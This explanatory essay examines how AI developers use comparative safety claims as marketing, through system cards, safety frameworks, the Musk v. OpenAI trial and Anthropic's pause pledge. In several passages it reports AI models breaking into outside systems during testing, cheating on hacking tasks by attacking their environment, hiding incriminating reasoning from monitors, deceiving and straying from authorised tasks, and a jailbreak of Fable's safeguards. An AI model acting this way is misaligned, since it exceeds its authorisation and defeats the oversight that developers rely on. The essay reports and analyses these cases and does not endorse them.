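# Safety Claims as Competitive Marketing Among AI Developers

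## What do AI companies claim when they say they are safer than a rival?

A comparative safety claim is a public statement that one company's product or conduct is safer than a rival's or the industry's. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers make these claims in product launches, in replies to the press, in court and in the technical reports they publish with new models. The best-known developers and their products are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse Spark) and xAI (Grok), which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

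AI companies have long competed on safety. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, describes how Anthropic has presented itself as more responsible than the other leading developers since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed a competitor's warnings as "fear-based marketing", and US states have gone to court over what AI companies told the public. A lot of money is at stake, as both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing by September 2026 to list their shares, at valuations that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, put at close to $2 trillion and more than $1 trillion respectively.

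To judge an AI company's claim that it is safer than a rival, readers need to know what the company means by "safe" and what sort of fact would make the claim true.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A company that calls a model safe may mean that it does little harm to the people who use it. A chatbot that encourages self-harm or feeds an eating disorder is unsafe in this sense, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests for both. The company may instead mean that the model is hard to misuse, giving little help to people who want to hurt others, for instance by making a weapon or breaking into computers. Or it may mean that the developer keeps control over the system, so that the model takes no serious action without authorisation.

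Real cases of loss of control emerged in the summer of 2026. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during its evaluations.

Developers make these distinctions themselves, but not all in the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra, treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to serious cyber harm, each with its own safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists malicious use and loss of control as the two primary categories of risk. Harm to an ordinary user in distress fits neither category, although xAI reported self-harm tests a year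 later in its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5.

A claim that one model is safer than another needs to specify in what sense, because a model can improve in one sense and get worse in another. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be its most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It also found that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a similar split. Astra respected security boundaries better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour.

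### System cards, safety frameworks and red teaming

Most of the evidence for these claims comes from documents the companies write about themselves. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, traces the custom to two sets of voluntary commitments. In July 2023, several leading companies agreed at the White House to publish reports on their major new models. In May 2024, a group including xAI promised at a summit in Seoul to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks.

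Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics from help with chemical weapons to scores on office work. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Its figures for rivals' models generally come from public leaderboards or from results those rivals chose to publish, though Anthropic ran some of the tests itself.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. A typical framework sets thresholds of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and attaches safeguards to each. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks. Nine include conditions for halting a model's release,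 and eight include conditions for halting its development. The frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own improvement, so a company could follow its framework fully and still sell a chatbot that harms vulnerable users.

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. The testers may be people or other AI models, and much of their work is looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced forbidden behaviour. OpenAI instead reported how often Astra refused, which was 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

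### Four kinds of claim

Some claims concern what happened to people once a product was in use. Musk made one when he contrasted suicides linked to ChatGPT with Grok's record. Such outcome claims come closest to what most customers want to know, but they are rare in company documents. Anthropic makes a similar claim when it reports that it caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from internal use. That figure has a proper denominator, but it covers only Anthropic's own staff and doesn't compare the model with any other company's.

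Claims based on test results are far more common. Meta wrote in its 2026 safety report on Muse Spark that the model showed "the lowest cyber-misuse compliance among peer models", meaning that it complied with harmful hacking requests less often than its competitors. Meta also disclosed that Muse Spark's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached the company's "high risk" category before Meta added safeguards, and that several behaviours still needed work. xAI went further and named its competitors. Its model card reports results from a test that xAI designed and keeps internal, which measures whether a coding agent honestly reports the work it has done. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 65% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 59%.

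Practice claims are about what a company does. In April 2025, after Google had released a new Gemini model without a model card, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that a fuller report was "forthcoming". The statement may well have been true, but it did not include any test results, and a model can undergo testing and do badly. In April 2026, Meta similarly claimed that it evaluates the models behind its apps across a broad range of risks before release, and it promised reports that would include where its evaluations fell short.

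Some safety claims are promises about what a company will do later. In the framework that METR examined, Meta said that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger, "we will stop development". Nobody can check such a promise until the condition arises, and the company can revise the text in the meantime. Meta had issued an updated framework by April 2026, and the version history on Google DeepMind's website shows four versions of its own framework in under two years. Revisions can make a policy stricter, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found in July 2026 that the largest of them had weakened key commitments.

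### What a checkable comparison needs

Any safety comparison between two companies can be checked only if it meets four conditions. One is that both companies' claims concern the same outcome. A company that says its model refuses more weapons questions has not rebutted a rival's claim that the model has harmed more teenagers, even if both statements are true.

A safety comparison between two products has to cover the same period or the same exposure, which is the amount of use that the number of harms is divided by to get a rate. If one chatbot is involved in ten serious incidents over a billion conversations and another in two over fifty million, the second has fewer incidents but four times the rate.

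Safety scores are comparable only if the test method is also the same. xAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests under jailbreak attack, while OpenAI's figure for Astra implies that about 8.5% of requests got past the model's refusals. This gap is very weak evidence that Grok is more than ten times as robust, because xAI used a broad mixture of attacks and topics, OpenAI tested only hacking, and each company chose its own prompts. Anthropic followed the right rule for a test of ability. Its launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, left out competitors' scores on a computer-use test because the task files had changed since those competitors ran it.

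Finally, an outsider needs enough access to repeat the measurement or inspect the records. Companies have a decent reason to keep test questions private, though, because a model that has seen the questions in its training data will get an inflated score. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, OpenAI worried that this had happened and built a private version from more recent software flaws. The private test is probably the better measurement, but outsiders cannot rerun it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt by Google DeepMind to get round this problem by running tests inside cryptographically secured computing environments.

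### Rivals on the release of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. In the same week an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Two safety researchers at competing companies then criticised xAI in public, and Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, collected their posts. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's conduct "completely irresponsible" and complained that xAI had published no information about any safety testing. Barak had hesitated to post because of working for a competitor, but insisted that "it's not about competition". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, Marks conceded, but they at least did something to assess safety before release and wrote down what they found: "xAI does not."

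These practice claims name a rival, and they combine two assertions, one much better supported than the other. The first was that xAI had published no safety report, which anyone could confirm at the time. xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the release. The second was that xAI had done no testing, which was a guess based on the company's silence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, called that guess "false" and said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. His statement was about as good evidence as Google's assurance three months earlier. Only xAI could have settled the matter, and it did not reply when Nolan asked whether a card existed.

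The critics worked for xAI's competitors, and Nolan notes that both Google and OpenAI had released models before publishing their system cards, but neither fact makes the complaint wrong. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), the model's entry in the company's cloud catalogue, later gave the complaint some support. It describes Grok 4 as "less aligned than other models evaluated", with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests, but does not name the models that did better. Microsoft was offering the model to its own customers, which gave it a reason to describe it favorably, although it is also a long-standing partner of OpenAI.

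### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. He testified in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, at a trial with a good deal of argument over who had really protected safety. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he said the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is itself a for-profit company.

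At the OpenAI trial, the company's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk's standing to speak about the dangers of AI rather than the dangers themselves, challenging the image of him as "the paladin of safety and regulation". When Savitt asked what he knew of OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk answered: "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (Ars Technica, 2026) counts this among the low points of his testimony, since xAI issues such cards too. Musk may not have recognized the term, however, because "safety card" is an informal name and xAI calls its documents model cards. Musk also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial.

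Musk's argument fits none of the four kinds of claim. He infers danger from a motive, and by the same reasoning xAI would be dangerous too. Savitt's reply has a similar weakness, because Musk could be inconsistent about safety and still be right about a competitor.

The court never resolved the question. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a nine-person jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the case ended before the jurors could weigh its merits. Those merits concerned Musk's donations and the founders' promises, so even a verdict on them would not have established whose products were safer.

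### September 2026

Early that September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI systems that could improve themselves. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of his warning. Anthropic responded that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

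Outside evidence supports the claim for at least one product. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged in June 2026 that the filters on Claude Fable 5 were "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model" (one of the most capable models of its time). For a while, asking "What is protein?" switched the user to a weaker model. Such filters protect against misuse, however, and Coxon was mainly worried about loss of control. Anthropic had just raised its own estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its September system card, citing the summer's incidents. The policy Anthropic pointed to is closer to Coxon's concern because it sets out when to slow development, but it is only a promise. City AM, citing the *Financial Times*, also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute had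 not received access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic did have other outside testers, including METR.

Strict filters don't appeal to everyone. Anthropic at first set up Fable 5 to give secretly degraded answers to people who wanted help training frontier models, but dropped the secrecy after an outcry from users. A month later, xAI wrote in its Grok 4.5 card, "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." The sentence names no company, but readers who had followed the dispute could easily have guessed that it referred to Anthropic.

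A company's tone is poor evidence of how careful it is. On 1 September, a week before Coxon's resignation, OpenAI and Anthropic both presented new models, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* noted the difference in tone. OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its framework. It described a two-week pause in some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and warned customers that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, the company known for caution, sounded more commercial. It advertised lower prices and less intrusive safeguards, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of its coding tool. Two days later, OpenAI greeted the release itself with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI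 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

Anthropic and OpenAI each compared their new model's safety only with that of their own models. Anthropic's launch table compares Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding, office work and science, but the safety part of the announcement compares it only with earlier Claude models. OpenAI compared Astra's safety with Sol's. In one test, researchers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement over Sol, but it doesn't show how Claude or Gemini would have behaved.

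Even within one company, how safe a model appears can depend on which model it is compared with. Anthropic announced at launch that Mythos 5.1 was better aligned (more likely to behave as its developers intend) than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on most measures. In the system card, it added that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Both statements are accurate, but a customer who read only the announcement would have seen only the more favourable comparison.

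Google had used the same kind of baseline in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), where it called Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date". Strictly speaking, claims of this sort are not comparative safety claims at all, since a company can beat its own past and still trail its competitors. Sorted by kind, the main statements from these eighteen months look like this:

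| Date | Statement | Kind of claim | Names a rival? | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Google: the new Gemini had "pre-release testing" | Practice | No | None at the time |
| May 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 is "our most secure model family to date" | Test result | No; own earlier models | Company white paper |
| July 2025 | Barak and Marks: xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report | Practice | Yes, xAI | The missing report, which anyone could look for |
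| 2026 | Meta: Muse Spark has the lowest cyber-misuse compliance | Test result | Only "peer models" | Meta's own safety report |
| April 2026 | Musk: a company seeking profit cannot be safe | None of the four; argues from motive | Yes, OpenAI | None |
| July 2026 | xAI: Grok 4.5 reports its own work more honestly | Test result | Yes, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among others | xAI's internal test |
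| September 2026 | OpenAI: Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | Test result | No; own earlier model | OpenAI's tests and system card |
| September 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 is better aligned than Mythos 5 | Test result | No; own earlier model | Mostly in-house tests, system card |
| September 2026 | Anthropic: "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" | Practice, with a promise | Only "the industry" | Its own testing and policy |

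## Why do companies advertise safety, and when should a buyer believe them?

Most of the statements in the table above take little effort to make. Any company can write "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" to a reporter, and one with weak safeguards has at least as much reason to do so as one with strong safeguards. A buyer therefore has to ask how much harder it would have been for a careless company to say or do the same thing.

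### What the buyer cannot see

Shoppers can judge the colour of a chair before they buy it, and diners can judge a meal once they have eaten it. But buyers can't judge the quality of some goods even after using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) calls these credence goods. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased.

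AI safety is largely a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge it even after using the product. Serious failures are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a product is safe. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in ten million conversations, a business that holds a million conversations with it has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If the chatbot were twice as dangerous, that chance would still be about 82%. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and loss of control can happen entirely inside the developer's own systems. ChatGPT subscribers could not have noticed that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing.

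Customers notice the drawbacks of safety measures, such as refused requests and switches to a weaker model, but they don't see the attacks that filters stop.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used second-hand cars to explain what happens to a market when buyers can't judge quality. The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. Suppose buyers would pay $30 a month for an assistant they knew to be carefully made and $20 for a careless one. If half the assistants on sale are of each kind and buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay about $25. A careful company that spends $27 a month per customer then loses $2 on each, while a careless one that spends $18 makes $7. The careful company cuts its safety spending or leaves the market, buyers come to expect carelessness, and the price gradually falls to $20. The careful company can't prevent this by telling buyers the truth, because its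 careless competitor can make the same claims.

AI buyers have some protection against misleading safety claims. A bank can demand audits and contract terms, and a scandal can expose a careless developer. But an ordinary subscriber lacks the access and expertise to check these claims.

### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) argues that employers who can't see how able an applicant is can still learn something from a degree, if less able people need more effort to earn one. For AI companies, a costly signal is an act that a careful company can take more easily than a careless one.

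Suppose a company promises never to release a model that fails a demanding set of tests. A careful company would rarely have to hold a model back because most of its models would pass, but a careless one would have to cancel launches or rebuild its products. Suppose also that a reputation for safety is worth 10 to either company, and that keeping the promise costs the careful one 6 and the careless one 15.

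| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a safety reputation | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of keeping the promise | 6 | 15 |
| Net result of keeping it | +4 | −5 |
| Cost of a slogan | 0 | 0 |
| Net result of the slogan, if buyers believe it | +10 | +10 |

Only the careful company keeps the promise, so a buyer who sees it kept can tell the two companies apart. The slogan doesn't help because both companies use it. Once buyers realise this, they stop believing the slogan, and neither company gets the 10 any longer.

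The example works only while the reputation is worth between 6 and 15. If it is worth 5, neither company gains by keeping the promise. If it is worth 20, the careless company comes out 5 ahead by keeping the promise too, and buyers can no longer tell the two apart. That may not matter much if keeping the promise makes products safer, because the careless company's products then become safer too.

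Timing is a harder problem. A company improves its reputation as soon as it makes a promise, but it has to keep the promise later, perhaps years later. If breaking the promise would lose it only 2 in trust, the careless company can make the promise, gain 10 from it, break it and finish 8 ahead. Until the company has to act on a promise, the promise's credibility therefore depends mostly on the penalty for breaking it.

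### Does safety sell?

All this assumes that a reputation for safety is valuable, and Anthropic evidently thinks it is. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, mentions safety on the cover. The prospectus presents the company's unusual structure as consistent with its commitment to safety and responsibility. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board.

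A structure like this could be a good costly signal, because a company that meant to cut corners would not want outsiders choosing its directors. But the signal is weaker if the structure is easy to undo. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

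A prospectus is a better guide than a press release to what a company believes about its business, because misleading investors can bring legal liability. Anthropic's prospectus runs to roughly 300 pages, about 94 of them on risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the document still plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If that is right, the lawyers and bankers who prepared the sale did not expect investors to pay more for shares in a company willing to make those sacrifices.

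The evidence from customers is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a term that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. The prospectus warns, according to Nolan, that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, drop them or ask for extra contractual protection. This principled refusal lost business, but it is also among the better costly signals in the industry, because a company indifferent to surveillance would have signed. It isn't evidence of how well Anthropic tests its models.

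Product quality seems to influence customers more quickly than reputation does. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz considers a slowdown. He attributes it to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker compared with its rivals', users' dislike of several Claude Opus releases, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Nothing suggests that buyers had changed their minds about which company was safer.

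The clearest case that safety benefits a company comes from hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, but that a similar effect on customers appears only "sometimes". Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and so not a neutral source, but the difference is plausible. A researcher choosing an employer can question friends inside the company and will see its practices after joining, so safety is much less of a credence good for researchers than for subscribers. A disappointed researcher can also resign publicly, as Jacob Coxon did.

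### The race to the top

Amodei's account of hiring is part of a larger theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic wants to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Publishing safety research also lets rivals copy the techniques. In terms of the example above, the theory is that a safety reputation can become valuable enough that even a careless company finds it worth paying for.

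Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. In its own review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies built filters similar to Anthropic's against biological weapons. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

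This kind of imitation doesn't prove that competition was the cause, since governments were pressing for the same documents at the Seoul summit. A framework is also easy to write, and the thresholds and vocabulary that rivals copied quickly are the easiest parts. A company's example can also lead others to lower their standards. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will use Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had done so by July 2026, which suggests the worry was reasonable, though it doesn't show who was following whom.

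Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that being safer than the competition is enough of an excuse for building something that might kill everyone. He thinks a company that takes on that job also takes on a duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to race. Amodei could answer that he is now asking for laws to slow the industry down, including his own company. Soares's objection would still hold even if every claim about Anthropic's better safeguards were true, because the race to the top concerns how safe companies are relative to each other, and the safest one could still be too dangerous.

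### "Fear-based marketing"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public, mainly because of its skill at hacking. Sam Altman dismissed this warning as "fear-based marketing".

The charge makes commercial sense. Warning that a model can break into most computers also advertises its ability, unlike a drug company's warning about side effects, because such a model can presumably also write very good software. The warning also gives the company a respectable reason to choose its customers, and it may persuade governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, sympathises with people who hear "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing" in such announcements, and he notes that Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, only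 two months later.

Thompson, a business analyst, nevertheless finds the danger believable and the cautious release justified. He traces the motive to the economics of the industry. Developers spend billions on a leading model, then lose their lead when competitors train cheaper models on its outputs. This gives a developer good business reasons to control access to its best model, whether or not the model is dangerous. Restricting access can therefore be both sincere and profitable, but because it is profitable, it is only weak evidence of sincerity.

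The events of June are awkward for both sides. Soon after Fable's release, someone found a way round its safeguards, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. If the warnings were just marketing, they had backfired badly. Yet Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that the software flaws it had exposed were simple ones that other public models could find. That may well have been correct, but Anthropic had stressed the danger when it introduced the product and emphasized how limited the danger was only after the government intervened.

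Altman's phrase fits OpenAI's later conduct as well as it fits Anthropic's. When OpenAI announced Astra's "Critical" rating, it also told customers that the new model was frighteningly capable. That alone is not a reason to dismiss either company's announcement. It is easier for outsiders to test whether a model can find software flaws than whether its developer is careful, so a warning about a model's abilities is one of the easier claims to check.

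### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter attacking the company's safety brand. The letter says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

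The letter is persuasive largely because of who signed it. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, describes the signatories as an alliance of people who rarely agree, including safety researchers, AI ethicists and accelerationists (who want AI built as fast as possible). Among them are the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Constantin also reports that the Center, in its accompanying announcement, accused Anthropic of three things: it presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, it dropped its pause commitment in February, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

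The first of these charges is the most damaging, and the prospectus gives it some support. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. He says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. A buyer who takes the brand to mean that Anthropic is holding back from the most dangerous kind of research is mistaken.

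The letter is incomplete as a safety comparison, though, because it never says that OpenAI, Google or xAI is safer than Anthropic, and its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. It singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", a complaint about advertising that could be fair even if Anthropic were the most careful developer. The letter also accuses the company of having "quietly" weakened its pledges, although Anthropic announced the February change in a public post explaining its reasons. Hendrycks, the Center's director, advises xAI, and one of xAI's co-founders signed the letter, but most of the signatories have no such connection.

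Investors bought the shares anyway. *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, reports that the share sale was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). By then the letter had over 1,000 signatures.

### The pause pledge

These three readings predict different behaviour when safety requires large sacrifices. A company in a race to the top should make them, at least while it can get other companies to follow, but a company using safety as marketing or as cover for a race should make only small ones.

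Anthropic's pledge to pause was one of the best-known promises in the industry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement.

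Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total danger depends on every developer, so if one stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

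This argument has merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Competitors were the obvious obstacle to any promise to stop. The pledge had always included an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee admits that it had "been easy to get the impression" that the company had made a commitment it could not back out of.

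The policy did impose some burden on Anthropic while it lasted. The company says it built better filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply, and it has kept them. But it never had to pause. For more than two years Anthropic had the reputation that came with the pledge, and it changed the terms when a pause became a real prospect. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

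Williams and Freund are less critical. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an open retreat to a promise that the company would have used a footnote to avoid keeping. They also point out that the old rule gave Anthropic a motive to decide that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a ruinous pause. The new policy replaces the pledge with regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals. It also commits Anthropic to make a serious effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is more effective and Anthropic can adopt it at similar cost. All of this is useful to a buyer, but the penalty for falling short is small because Anthropic sets the goals and mostly judges its own progress.

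### A shelved model and a delayed one

Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 had immediate drawbacks for the companies that made them. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

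Giving up a flagship launch while preparing to sell shares is expensive, so it is much better evidence of concern for safety than any slogan. But a model that deceives its users and strays from its task is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. The loss was also limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The decision would have been stronger evidence if customers would never have noticed the faults.

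Anthropic's delay is closer to that case. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

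Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland rates a second measure more highly. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on building better ones. If Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

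The two-to-three-day figure measures the delay's benefit to the world, but a signal's credibility depends on what the sender gives up, so the figure doesn't show that the delay was meaningless as a signal. Anthropic was earning about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the next model would have raised that by a tenth, selling it six weeks later would cost the company nearly $800 million. The true figure could be far lower because Anthropic may make up some of the time. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

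Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. That is a gain of more than $100 billion at the valuation of the share sale. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution, particularly because the essay announcing the delay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors. But if markets regularly rewarded caution, even a careless company would soon have a financial reason to be cautious. The delay would then reveal less about Anthropic's character, and Amodei's race to the top would be working.

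The timing can be interpreted in more than one way. The announcement came eleven days after the shares began trading, so it did not help sell them. It also came twelve days after the MisAnthropic Statement, so it may have been partly an answer to critics. In October, Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The six-week delay is short, but longer than the company had led investors to expect.

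### Why airlines keep quiet

By custom, airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than one another, even though a crash can kill their customers. The custom extends to the films they show. In *Rain Man* (1988), Dustin Hoffman's character refuses to fly with any airline but Qantas, because it has never crashed. At least fifteen major airlines cut the scene from their in-flight version, but Qantas kept it.

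Airlines avoid advertising safety partly because telling people "we crash less" reminds them that aeroplanes crash, and some of them will take the train instead. The airline also risks humiliation if it later has an accident, because the accident will be public and official investigators will publish the cause. Major airlines also have little safety advantage over each other to advertise. In rich countries a regulator must certify an airline before it can carry passengers, and can ground it afterwards. Fatal accidents are so rare that passengers can reasonably treat the major carriers as equally safe and choose by price.

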